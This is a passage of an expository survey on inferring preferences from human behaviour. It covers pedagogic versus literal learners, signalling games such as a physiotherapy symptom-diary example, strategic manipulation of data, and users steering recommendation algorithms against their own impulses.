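The theorem compares two mistakes, so it doesn't settle by itself which assumption a designer should choose. A pedagogic learner does better with real teachers, so the choice also depends on how common they are. In the grass example, the pedagogic learner has the lower average error if more than 60% of people teach. A learner that knew the true share could do better than either learner by using that share in Bayes' theorem. If 60% of people taught, the probability that the grass is allowed should fall to 1/6 after one walk on the pavement.

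### What happened with real demonstrators

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the coloured-tile demonstrations. They took their model of teaching from a follow-up by the same group, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). In this model, the person earns the usual points plus a bonus at every step:

bonus = κ × (learner's new belief in the true reward function − its old belief)

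The learner in the formula is literal, and κ sets how much the person cares about teaching it. For seven of the eight reward functions, this model explained the moves of the people told to teach significantly better than a model without teaching did. In the other group, it did so for only one reward function.

Each learner guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner did with people who were. With people told to teach, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic learner, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The theorem predicts that the pedagogic learner would do better here, and it did when Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model in some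 way that hurts the pedagogic learner more than the literal one.

Milli and Dragan suggest that some of the people told to teach were just doing the task. When they fitted both models to each participant, the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of the people told to teach, while the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the other group. In simulations where people taught only 70.0% of the time, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

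A person may also teach with some moves and not with others. The best fit to the instructed teachers' behaviour gave each move a 50% chance of coming from the teaching model. When every simulated person behaved this way, the pedagogic learner was right 97% of the time. When each simulated person instead had the mixture estimated for an individual participant, accuracy fell back to 90%, so the differences between people seem to matter more than the average.

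Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this explanation isn't enough. With an accuracy of 90%, the pedagogic learner would still beat the literal one. Real teachers must depart from the model in other ways too, and nobody has identified them all. One clue comes from a simpler experiment in Ho and colleagues' 2016 paper, where people had to show which of three squares held a reward. Those told to teach swerved more often on their way to one of the squares, although the researchers' model predicted no difference there. The researchers guess that people swerved to signal that they were now heading straight for the goal.

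Human observers seem to cope better than the pedagogic learner. In the 2018 follow-up, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 demonstrations to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 50% higher when the demonstrator had been told to teach. They were also 14% higher when the observer had been told that the demonstrator was trying to show them something, and the researchers found no significant evidence that this increase depended on whether the observer had been told the truth. Expecting to be taught can therefore help human observers, but the 14% increase only just reached statistical significance, and it may have occurred because the information made people watch more closely.

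### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic learner by giving it a more accurate model of teachers, the mixture of teaching and ordinary moves. This model predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, but the learner's guesses about the rewards didn't improve.

They use a small example with nine observations to show that a model can even predict choices better and infer preferences worse. Suppose nine customers at a café order as follows:

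| Customers | Coffee | Water | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 coffee lovers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 tea lovers | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Under model A, everyone orders their favourite drink two thirds of the time and water one third of the time. Model B is the same for coffee lovers, but its tea lovers order water two thirds of the time and tea one third. Model A matches the table exactly. It gives these nine orders a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, four times their probability under model B.

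Now suppose the learner sees only the orders and has to infer who loves what, starting from even odds for each customer. Coffee and tea give the customer away under both models, so only the three orders of water matter. Under model A, water reveals nothing, and the learner gives each of these customers a 50% chance of being what they are. The probability of getting all three right is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Under model B, someone who orders water is a tea lover with probability 2/3. Two of the three really are, so the probability is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, a slip that would reverse the result.)

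Model B scores higher because its mistake cancels another one. The learner assumes that the two kinds of customer are equally common, but there are twice as many tea lovers. With the correct proportions, model A would score 0.148 and model B only 0.128. The example therefore can't explain what went wrong with the coloured tiles, where all eight reward functions came up equally often and the learner was right to assume so.

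But the same problem can also arise when a model predicts behaviour better because it captures habits that everyone shares, such as how often people loop. These habits don't help the learner tell one reward function from another. Hong and colleagues' hopeful bound doesn't rule this out, because it only limits how large the error in the inferred rewards can be. A better model can still have a larger error than a worse one without exceeding its limit.

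### Guessing whether someone is teaching

These results come from one small grid, eight reward functions and one group of online workers, who believed they were teaching a person rather than a machine. The results don't show that a literal learner is best in every setting.

A learner might also avoid committing to either assumption. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, point out that an observer could simultaneously infer what someone wants and whether they are trying to show it. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, tested a related idea with language. In their experiment, 99 people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms and sent 2,772 messages in total. A guide could give an instruction, such as to take the spotted green mushroom, or a description, such as that spots are worth 1 point. Some tourists would visit only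 the patch the guide could see, while others would go on to one or three unknown patches.

Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the rest. A learner can therefore infer from the type of message how far ahead the guide was thinking. The table shows the average reward that different learners would earn in new patches after hearing one message.

| Learner | Average reward |
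|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Assumes the guide is thinking of one patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes the guide is thinking of four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows the true number of patches | 0.93 |
| Infers the number from the message | 0.94 |

Inferring what the guide had in mind worked better than assuming it. It even worked slightly better than knowing the true number of patches, presumably because guides didn't always plan as the model expected.

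Every learner that looked for the guide's intentions beat the literal one. This literal learner is much weaker than Milli and Dragan's, though, so the results don't clearly conflict. After an instruction, it takes the named mushroom if it can and otherwise chooses at random, so it learns nothing about which features are valuable. On descriptions, which it does use to infer values, it earned slightly more (0.07 on average) than the learner that inferred the number of patches. That learner allowed for guides who exaggerate to get a good result, but real guides almost always told the truth. The literal interpretation was again safer when people didn't behave as the model assumed.

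Some simulations also favour learners that look beyond the literal meaning. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), learners who were still working out what words mean struggled if they took a speaker's hints literally, and did significantly better with a model of the speaker. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani trained artificial agents to stack blocks. Pairing a pragmatic learner with a teacher that avoided ambiguous demonstrations sped up learning compared with standard learning from demonstrations, especially when demonstrations were few. But their pragmatic learner gets a bonus in training for working out its own goals from its own movements, and doesn't assume that anyone is teaching, so this result doesn't show what happens when a learner wrongly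 assumes it is being taught.

### Helping people teach

More recent experiments support the idea that people differ in how they teach. In *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, participants saw the route a learner had taken through a network of points with different rewards. The learner knew only some of the connections, and the participant could reveal one. Some participants worked out which connections the learner was missing. Others used a rule of thumb, such as revealing a connection between high-reward points whether or not the learner already knew it.

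People who use such a rule are trying to teach, but neither of Milli and Dragan's models describes them. They could account for some of the unexplained errors, although these participants taught facts about a network rather than their own preferences.

Language models are more uniform teachers. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave several of them the same task and found that most were best described as ideal teachers that infer what the learner doesn't know. A pedagogic learner tested on language models instead of people might therefore seem more reliable than it would be with real users.

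Whether people teach a machine also depends on how the machine behaves. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robots followed a script and learned nothing, but their gaze and responses made them appear to be learning. People still exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing. When a robot learned only after the session ended, people couldn't see what it had misunderstood and gave less varied demonstrations.

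Milli and Dragan suggest building learners that are easier to teach, instead of learners that rely on subtle assumptions about their teachers. One way might be to prompt people to think about what the learner doesn't know. In the network experiment, some participants first had to mark three connections that the learner might be missing. They taught better than participants who didn't do this, and they still taught better after the researchers removed the step.

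## Demonstrators with something to gain from being misread

The teachers in the last two sections wanted the learner to understand them, even when they taught badly. Other people benefit when the learner misunderstands them. A shopper who loves a coat may act bored so that the seller lowers the price, someone with a mild backache may limp into a clinic, and one of many raters may exaggerate to pull the average closer to their own opinion. The learner can't assume these actions are honest, but it can still learn from them by working out which kinds of people would find each action worth the trouble.

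Economists call this situation a signalling game. The demonstrator knows their own type and chooses an action. The learner sees the action but not the type, and responds. Unlike the players in an assistance game, the two can receive different payoffs. If their payoffs were always the same, the demonstrator would have no reason to mislead. For example, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a person who tells a robot about their preferences. The robot then chooses whether to act, do nothing or leave the decision to the person. The two share the same goals, so the person has no incentive to lie.

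### A diary that is harder to fake than to write

Suppose a learner decides who gets a course of physiotherapy. Half the applicants have a strong need and half have a mild one. The course is worth 4 to any applicant who gets it, but the learner gains 4 by treating someone with a strong need and loses 4 by treating someone with a mild one. It is therefore willing to treat an applicant whose need is at least as likely to be strong as mild.

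Applicants can hand in a symptom diary. A diary covering e weeks takes someone with a strong need e units of effort, because they only have to write down what happened. It takes someone with a mild need 2e units, because they have to invent symptoms and keep the story consistent. The learner can't distinguish real entries from invented ones. It treats everyone whose diary reaches a minimum length, the bar.

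With a bar of one week, a person with a strong need gains 4 − 1 = 3 by writing the diary, and a person with a mild need gains 4 − 2 = 2. Everyone writes one, so the learner gains no information. If the bar is above 2 weeks, the effort outweighs the value of the treatment for people with a mild need, so they don't write one. Above 4 weeks, people with a strong need don't either. The diary therefore separates the two groups only if the bar is between 2 and 4 weeks.

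This depends on inventing symptoms being harder than recording real ones. If both were equally easy, no requirement could separate the two groups, because anything one group could meet, the other could too.

### When beliefs and choices fit together

The learner's rule also has to make sense, given who ends up clearing the bar. The usual standard is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Benavoli and colleagues set out as a list of requirements. In the diary game, they are:

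1. For every diary it might receive, including ones that nobody hands in, the learner has a belief about the applicant's type.
2. The learner's response to each diary is the best one for the learner, given that belief.
3. Each type of applicant chooses the diary that is best for them, given how the learner will respond.
4. If some applicants do hand in a particular diary, the learner's belief about it follows from Bayes' theorem.

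A three-week requirement works. People with a strong need gain 1 by meeting it, while people with a mild need would lose 2, so they hand in nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the learner is then certain that a three-week diary comes from someone with a strong need and a missing diary from someone with a mild one. The learner's best response is to treat the first person and refuse the second. This is a separating equilibrium, because the different types act differently and the learner can tell them apart.

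Nobody hands in a two-week diary, so Bayes' theorem doesn't limit what the learner can believe about someone who does. If the learner believes that such an applicant has a mild need, it refuses them. People with a strong need then have to write a third week, and the learner never sees evidence against its belief.

A bar of one week is also an equilibrium. All applicants clear it, so the learner still puts the probability of a strong need at one half and treats them all. It would assume that anyone who handed in less had a mild need. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium, because the types act alike and reveal nothing. In another pooling equilibrium, nobody writes anything and the learner treats everybody. Neither would be an equilibrium if only 40% of applicants had a strong need, since the learner would then lose by treating everyone.

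Equilibria can also be partly revealing. At a bar of exactly 2, people with a mild need neither gain nor lose by writing a diary. If half of them write one, the learner's probability that a diary comes from someone with a strong need is two thirds.

### Spence's job market

The diary game is a version of the one *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) used to explain why employers reward education. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers pay people what they expect them to produce. Education teaches workers nothing useful, and an amount y of it costs the less productive ones y and the more productive ones y/2. If employers pay 2 to workers who have a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else, any requirement between 1 and 2 is worth meeting only for the more productive workers.

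There are infinitely many such bars, and a higher one makes the productive workers spend more on education without sorting people any better. In the diary game, raising the bar from two weeks to four likewise takes away everything that people with a strong need gain from treatment.

Signalling can even leave everybody worse off. If half of Spence's workers are of each type and nobody gets an education, employers pay everyone 1.5. In a separating equilibrium, the less productive workers get 1. The others get 2, but their education costs them more than 0.5, so they also end up below 1.5. Any one of them who skipped education would do no better, because employers would assume that worker was the less productive type. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) calculate that when N candidates compete for a single prize by signalling, (N − 1)/N of the surplus is lost, which is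 half with two candidates and 90% with ten.

In Spence's model, employers keep learning from the people they hire, but this doesn't move them towards a better equilibrium because they see only workers with no education and workers who just reach the bar, and both groups are as productive as expected. Spence shows that men and women with identical abilities and costs could therefore face different bars indefinitely, such as 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. A learner that kept separate statistics for young and old applicants could similarly demand much longer diaries from one group, and every new case would seem to confirm its standards.

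### Messages that cost nothing

People often tell a learner what they want, which takes no effort whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies such messages about a single number, such as how much help someone needs. It shows that the person in effect reveals only a range that contains the number.

Suppose people need from 0 to 10 hours of help a week, with every amount equally likely. The learner's objective is to give each person exactly what they need, but each person wants one hour more than that. If the learner granted every request in full, people would ask for an extra hour. If it then subtracted an hour from each request, they would ask for two extra.

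A cruder language is stable. People who need less than three hours ask for "a little", and people who need more ask for "a lot". Each group gets its average need, which is 1.5 hours for the first and 6.5 for the second. Someone who needs exactly three hours would like four, which is 2.5 hours from either offer, so they don't mind which they get. Everyone who needs less prefers the smaller offer and everyone who needs more prefers the larger one, so nobody gains by changing their request.

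With a difference of one hour, no equilibrium has more than two ranges. If people wanted only six minutes more than they needed, there could be up to seven. If they wanted at least 2.5 extra hours, their messages would reveal nothing. Whatever the difference, there is also an equilibrium in which the learner ignores people's messages and they have no reason to be accurate.

### Signalling with mistakes

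The calculations so far assume that people never choose the worse option. Now suppose that applicants choose between a diary that just reaches the bar and no diary according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The learner still treats everyone who reaches the bar.

| Bar (weeks) | Strong need: share who clear it | Mild need: share who clear it | Probability of strong need after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
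| 1 | 95% | 88% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 73% | 12% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 50% | 2% | 0.97 |

If applicants were perfectly rational, a bar just above 2 would be the lowest that separates the groups. A learner that assumed such rationality would be certain that everyone who cleared this bar needed treatment, when the correct probability is only about 64%. A higher bar makes the diary better evidence but turns away more of the people who need treatment. A bar of 3 leads to the right decision for 81% of applicants, compared with 69% for a bar of 2 and 74% for a bar of 4.

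But a learner that is 64% confident may hesitate to treat people, and if it hesitates, the diary is less worth writing. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the idea of equilibrium to cover this. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player favours better actions without always choosing the best one, and every player takes the others' errors into account. If the errors follow the Boltzmann formula, the diary game has two conditions:

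P(diary | type) ∝ exp(β × (4 × P(treatment | diary) − cost of the diary))

P(treatment | diary) = exp(β × (8p − 4)) / (exp(β × (8p − 4)) + 1)

Here p is the learner's probability, given the diary, that the applicant has a strong need, and 8p − 4 is the learner's expected gain from treating them. p follows from the first line by Bayes' theorem, so each line depends on the other.

With a bar of 2 and a β of 1 for both sides, the two lines agree when 71% of people with a strong need and 25% of people with a mild need write the diary. The learner then assigns a probability of 0.74 that someone who writes one has a strong need. It treats 87% of applicants who write a diary and 14% of those who don't. A diary therefore raises the chance of treatment by 73 percentage points, so writing one is worth 2.9 instead of 4. The lower value deters people with a mild need more than people with a strong need,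 which makes the diary better evidence than it was when the learner treated everyone who wrote one.

Allowing for errors also determines what the learner should infer from choices that nobody makes in equilibrium. In the pooling equilibrium with a bar of one week, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows almost any belief about someone who hands in nothing. If people make Boltzmann errors with a β of 1, 5% of those with a strong need and 12% of the others hand in nothing, so Bayes' theorem gives a 28% probability of a strong need. At a β of 5, the probability is below 1%. People with a strong need hand in nothing less often because they lose more by it (3 instead of 2), and the relative gap widens as people become more careful.

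McKelvey and Palfrey show that as Boltzmann errors shrink to zero, quantal response equilibria approach ordinary, error-free ones. In nearly all games, following the equilibria as the errors shrink also picks out a single error-free equilibrium. A learner could use this method to choose among the many equilibria that Spence found, but real people might not end up in the one it selects.

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that if the errors can take any form, some quantal response equilibrium fits any behaviour in any game where players choose once and simultaneously. This remains true even under strong restrictions on the errors. A good fit is therefore evidence only if the researcher restricts the errors further beforehand, for example by using the Boltzmann formula. The result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem,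 but here the researcher already knows what everyone wants.

Players in a quantal response equilibrium also correctly predict how often everyone else will make mistakes, which is a strong assumption for applicants filling in a form. *Free-Energy Equilibria*, a workshop paper, proposes a more general framework in which players can have biased or wrong models of the world.

### When a long diary shows only keenness

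People differ in writing skill as well as need. Suppose half of those with a mild need are fluent writers who can invent symptoms as easily as others record real ones. They will meet any standard that people with a strong need will meet. After seeing a diary, the learner's probability that its writer has a strong need is then at most two thirds, and a stricter standard doesn't raise it.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem in general. Each person has a natural action, what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and a gaming ability, how easily they can exaggerate. The learner sees a single action that depends on both. As the stakes rise, the action reveals more about people's gaming ability and less about what they would naturally do. Showing the same action to more observers can have this effect too. For instance, if an insurer began using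 the physiotherapy diaries to set payouts, the diaries could become less informative for the learner that was already using them.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a second paper by Frankel and Kartik (2019), asks what the learner should do about it. Their model has a simple form:

observed action = natural action + m × k × gaming ability

The learner bases its decision on k times the observed action, plus a constant, so k is the weight it gives the action. A separate constant, m, measures how easy the action is to manipulate in general. People distort the action more when k is larger.

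Suppose the learner's objective is to make its decision match the natural action as closely as possible. Let natural actions and gaming ability be uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.87, and let m be 1. The table gives the average squared error for four learners, all of which correct for the average amount of exaggeration.

| Learner | k | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the action | 0 | 1.00 |
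| Ignores the gaming | 1 | 0.87 |
| Refits to new data until nothing changes | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Commits in advance to the best k | 0.6 | 0.27 |

The learner that ignores the gaming does little better than one that ignores the data. Refitting removes most of the error, and committing to a slightly lower k removes a little more. Frankel and Kartik prove that lowering k slightly always helps in their model when refitting leads to a single positive k. At that k, giving the action slightly less weight barely reduces accuracy by itself, and it discourages some gaming.

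The commitment is hard to keep. Once people have adjusted to a k of 0.6, a k of 0.76 would fit their data better, and if developers regularly retrained the learner on recent data, k would drift back to 0.7. Competition creates the same pressure. A bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to banks that didn't, even if lending would be more accurate with every bank underusing the scores.

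The result also assumes that exaggeration is pure waste. If keeping a diary helped people recover, the learner might want to encourage it. In the simpler games above, where people differ only in their need, such a commitment would not make the learner more accurate, because a separating equilibrium already reveals everyone's type.

### Holding back early

A person who meets the same learner repeatedly has another reason to hide their preferences, because the learner may later use their choices against them. Economists call the result the ratchet effect. For example, a factory worker whose target is raised the month after they beat it soon learns to avoid beating targets.

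Suppose a learner sets the price of coffee for each customer on two consecutive days. Half the customers value a cup at 5 and half at 3. On the first day, the learner charges 4. A customer who values coffee at 5 would gain 1 by buying, but buying would reveal this valuation, and the learner would charge them 5 the next day. If they refuse, they look like everyone else. The learner does best to charge 3 on the second day, because selling to everyone at 3 earns more than selling to half of them at 5. Refusing gains them 2 in total, compared with 1 for buying, so nobody buys on the first day.

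A lower price doesn't reveal anything either. Customers who value coffee at 5 won't buy on the first day unless the price is 3 or less, and at that price the others buy too. A standard IRL learner assumes that people ignore the observer, so it would infer from a refusal at 4 that the customer doesn't like coffee very much.

The customers would choose more openly if the learner could promise to charge everyone 3 on the second day. Those who value coffee at 5 would then buy at 4 on the first day, and the learner would find out who they were but couldn't profit from knowing. Even without this promise, a first-day price just under 4 would separate the customers if they cared only half as much about the second day.

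One can compromise between using the data fully and ignoring it. Frankel and Kartik describe a result by Bonatti and Cisternas about firms that set prices using a score based on consumers' past purchases. The firms learn more and earn more if the score gives recent purchases less weight than would seem best, because consumers then have less reason to distort their demand.

None of this arises in an assistance game, because the learner uses what it learns only for the person's benefit. But people may not believe that a real system works this way. A physiotherapy patient who expects to lose their place as soon as they improve has a reason to keep reporting pain. Some people also hold back to protect themselves from their own impulses, like the users of recommendation algorithms discussed in the next section.

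### Working backwards from strategic play

If people act strategically, a learner can include the strategy in its model of their behaviour. For example, a driver may take a slow back road because they expect everyone else to take the main road, not because they like back roads. Researchers in inverse game theory try to infer preferences from this sort of behaviour.

In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) describe each possible outcome by features such as travel time and distance, which they assume drivers weight in unknown ways. Their method replaces optimality with regret, which here means how much a driver could gain by changing route while the others kept to theirs. It looks for predictions with no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights are, and chooses the one that adds the least further structure (the maximum-entropy one). They tested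 the method on a simulated routing game and on data about hotel chains entering markets in Texas.

This can predict behaviour well without establishing what people want. As in ordinary IRL, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because any pattern of traffic is an equilibrium among drivers who don't care how they travel. Krishnamurthy (2025) warns in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that any data may pass tests for equilibrium play unless the researcher restricts the kind of game. One option is to allow only potential games, in which a single function captures every player's incentive to change their action.

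The choice of equilibrium also matters. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) reviews methods for inferring rewards from several people at once. It found that the standard assumption, that everyone plays a best reply to everyone else, describes people poorly. Looser assumptions did better, including those that allow Boltzmann-like errors and those in which people reason about each other's reasoning to a limited depth.

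In *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data*, Qian and Yu (2026) inferred what goods were worth to traders without solving for an equilibrium. They used records of more than 9,000 experimental markets in which buyers and sellers posted prices, changed them as often as they liked, and traded whenever a bid met an asking price. Buyers had good reason to bid less than a unit was worth to them. The experimenters had assigned these values in advance, so Qian and Yu could check their inferences against them.

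They first trained a neural network to imitate the traders and used it to simulate markets. They then placed an artificial buyer in these markets and trained it by reinforcement learning to bid as profitably as it could for any given value. For each real buyer, they searched for the values that made the artificial buyer's bids most like the real ones. The inferred values were off by about 23 on average, compared with 57 for the best rival method. The average squared error was 1,033, compared with 4,123 for the rival.

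The inferences depended heavily on the buyers' assumed attitude to risk. A bid of 90 may come from someone who values a unit at 100 and is anxious to get it, or from someone who values it at 200 and is willing to gamble on a bargain. When Qian and Yu assumed cautious buyers, they underestimated most of the values. Their results were more accurate when they assumed that buyers liked risk. Their method estimates the attitude to risk along with the values, but it fits one number to all buyers. If buyers differ in their taste for risk, a low bid could still reflect either a low value or a willingness to gamble.

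The traders hid their values from each other, not from Qian and Yu, who analysed the records afterwards and couldn't affect anyone's profits. If the market's operator used the same method to set fees based on each buyer's inferred value, buyers would have a reason to change how they bid. The method would then have to model how buyers respond to having their values inferred, which these data can't show.

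### Masking an objective

Some demonstrators want to stop observers from inferring their preferences at all. Krishnamurthy's example is a radar that adapts its signals to the targets it is tracking. An enemy who infers what the radar is designed to maximise can predict how it will behave and jam it.

The enemy first checks whether the radar's responses are consistent with maximising some objective. Economists have a similar test for shoppers, which looks for choices that contradict each other as prices change. The more comfortably the true objective passes the test, the more confident the enemy can be about it. The radar can therefore protect itself by giving up a little performance so that its true objective barely passes. A shopper could similarly hide their preferences by occasionally buying things they don't much want. Krishnamurthy reports that in simulated examples, small sacrifices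 in performance hid the radar's objective to a significant degree.

This protection works against an enemy who takes the radar's behaviour at face value. An enemy who expected masking could treat barely consistent behaviour as a sign of it, and would then consider objectives that fit the behaviour less well. The radar would have to account for this when choosing how much performance to give up, so the two would be playing a signalling game after all.

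## Steering a recommendation algorithm against one's own impulses

If someone keeps watching gossip videos but would rather see fewer of them, a recommendation algorithm that learns from what they watch will infer the wrong preference. To correct it, they have to skip videos they are tempted to watch.

### When longer sessions are worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a recommendation algorithm to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

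In their model, a deliberate self and an impulsive self share control of a session on a platform. Each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The deliberate self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and q is the probability, after each item, that it still wants more. The impulsive self finds an item irresistible with probability p, and then moves straight on to the next one whatever the deliberate self wants. A session therefore has a worthwhile part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and a wasted part, which lasts p/(1 − p):

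session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate self anticipates all this and stays away from the platform if the value would be negative. In the table, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More satisfying | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More tempting | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
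| More tempting still | 4/5 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Any more tempting than that | 4/5 | above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third, even if it wants to help its users. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. But if the items that are hardest to put down are also more valuable, making the feed more tempting can help the user up to a point.

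Kleinberg and colleagues count only the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones, the same normative assumption that Peysakhovich made about the dieter. The user in their model can stay or leave but cannot change the feed.

### A game with two selves and an algorithm

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who can influence what the algorithm recommends next. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her deliberate self decides whether to start what the algorithm recommends, and her impulsive self then decides how long to let it play.

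In this illustration, *a* is the singer's music and *b* is the calm music. A run of *a* lasts 10 songs on average and is worth 0.8 to the listener, while a run of *b* lasts 5 songs on average and is worth 1. Shirali writes r for these rewards and 1/α for the average length of a run, so α(*a*) is 0.1 and α(*b*) is 0.2. The algorithm is meant to keep music playing for as long as possible. Other listeners also play *a* for longer, but they actually prefer it. The algorithm can't observe which type of listener it has, so it assigns a probability to each.

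The users move first. Each type commits to a policy, which sets how often it accepts each kind of music. The algorithm knows these policies, updates its probabilities with Bayes' theorem after every acceptance or refusal, and recommends whatever leads to the most listening. Shirali justifies this order by pointing out that platforms have enough data to work out how their users behave.

The woman has to accept the singer's music less than half the time if she wants the algorithm to stop recommending it. If she accepted it half the time, each recommendation would lead to 0.5 × 10 = 5 songs on average, the same as a recommendation of calm music. If she accepted it more often, the algorithm would keep recommending the singer even if it had inferred with certainty that she preferred calm music.

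The algorithm's best reply turns out to be simple. It recommends one kind of music until the user refuses it, then switches to the other for the rest of the session. It can do this because the model assumes that users always accept their favourite, so a refusal shows that the music isn't their favourite. Each type would therefore produce a predictable amount of listening if the session started with a, and another amount if it started with b. Let h be the first amount minus the second, and let λ be the probability of the type. The algorithm starts with a if

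sum over types of λ × h ≥ 0

This rule is linear in the algorithm's beliefs, because it only multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds up the results. For a user who always accepts b and accepts a with probability f,

h = (f/α(a) − 1/α(b)) / (1 − γ_A × f)

where γ_A is the algorithm's discount rate.

### Why other listeners make steering hard

Suppose γ_A is 0.9. A listener who accepts everything plays five more songs every time the algorithm recommends the singer, so their h is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. A listener who always refuses the singer has an h of −5, because the algorithm loses one run of calm music and then switches. One listener who accepts everything therefore cancels out ten who refuse. The algorithm will start with the singer's songs unless at least 10/11 of users (91%) refuse her.

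Users who would prefer calm music but give in to the singer also have an h of 50, so their lack of restraint makes steering harder for everyone who shares their taste. Users could deliberately try to steer the algorithm in the same direction. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies people who engage with content partly so that the algorithm will recommend it to others.

### The critical horizon

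If enough users refuse the singer, the algorithm starts with calm music and the woman doesn't have to give anything up. Otherwise, she can get calm music only by refusing a recommendation she would have enjoyed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on her own discount rate, γ. Accepting the singer every time is worth r(a)/(1 − γ) to her. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and calm music from the next recommendation onwards, which is worth γ × r(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b).

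Shirali expresses this in terms of her effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. She should refuse if

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

The right side is the critical horizon, which is 5 for rewards of 1 and 0.8. A woman with a horizon of 4 accepts the singer every time, so the algorithm has no reason to recommend anything else. Although she moved first and knew what she wanted, she ends up serving the algorithm's goal instead of her own. Over 100 recommendations, she gets a total reward of 80, but she would have got 99 by refusing the first one.

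The critical horizon is longer when the two kinds of music are closer in value. If the singer's music were worth 0.95, the horizon would be 20, although she would then lose only 0.05 each time she gave in.

### A button with a small cost

Without a button, refusing the music is the only way the woman can show what she wants. Suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button, and pressing it takes a little effort, worth 0.1 to her. She can now press the button and still listen to the singer sometimes, as long as she accepts just under half of those recommendations. The first one is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 to her instead of nothing, so she needs less patience. If c is the cost of pressing the button, the critical horizon becomes

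(r(b) − [r(a) × α(a)/α(b) − c]) / (r(b) − r(a)) = (1 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 3.5

The button separates the types of listener because they want different music to play next. A listener who prefers the singer would give up 0.1 only to lose the music they like, so they never press it, and a single press is enough to show that the user prefers calm music. The symptom diary in the last section instead separated people because keeping it took some of them more effort than others.

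The button would help even more if it had no cost. The critical horizon is 3 at a cost of zero and returns to 5 at a cost of 0.4. A small cost might discourage careless clicks on a real platform, but the users in Shirali's model never click carelessly.

A more ambitious version would let people tell the algorithm what they want in ordinary language. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a feed that follows such instructions and keeps a list of them, so users can later strengthen, weaken or change each one. The proposal is partly a response to the problem that people who habitually engage with addictive content get more of it. Like the button, it lets people say what they want on reflection, without having to resist tempting content at that moment.

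### How far real platforms and users fit the model

Shirali's algorithm responds perfectly to a button because it has exact information about which users press it and why. Real buttons can have much less effect. In *Does this button work?*, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used data from 22,722 volunteers to examine how often YouTube recommended videos similar to ones users had already rejected.

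| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |

A user whose button works about one time in ten has much less reason to press it than the woman in the example.

However, changes in what people watch can have a lasting effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommendation algorithm learned from this, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. This suggests that users can influence a real algorithm, though these users weren't trying to and the platform hadn't intended the result.

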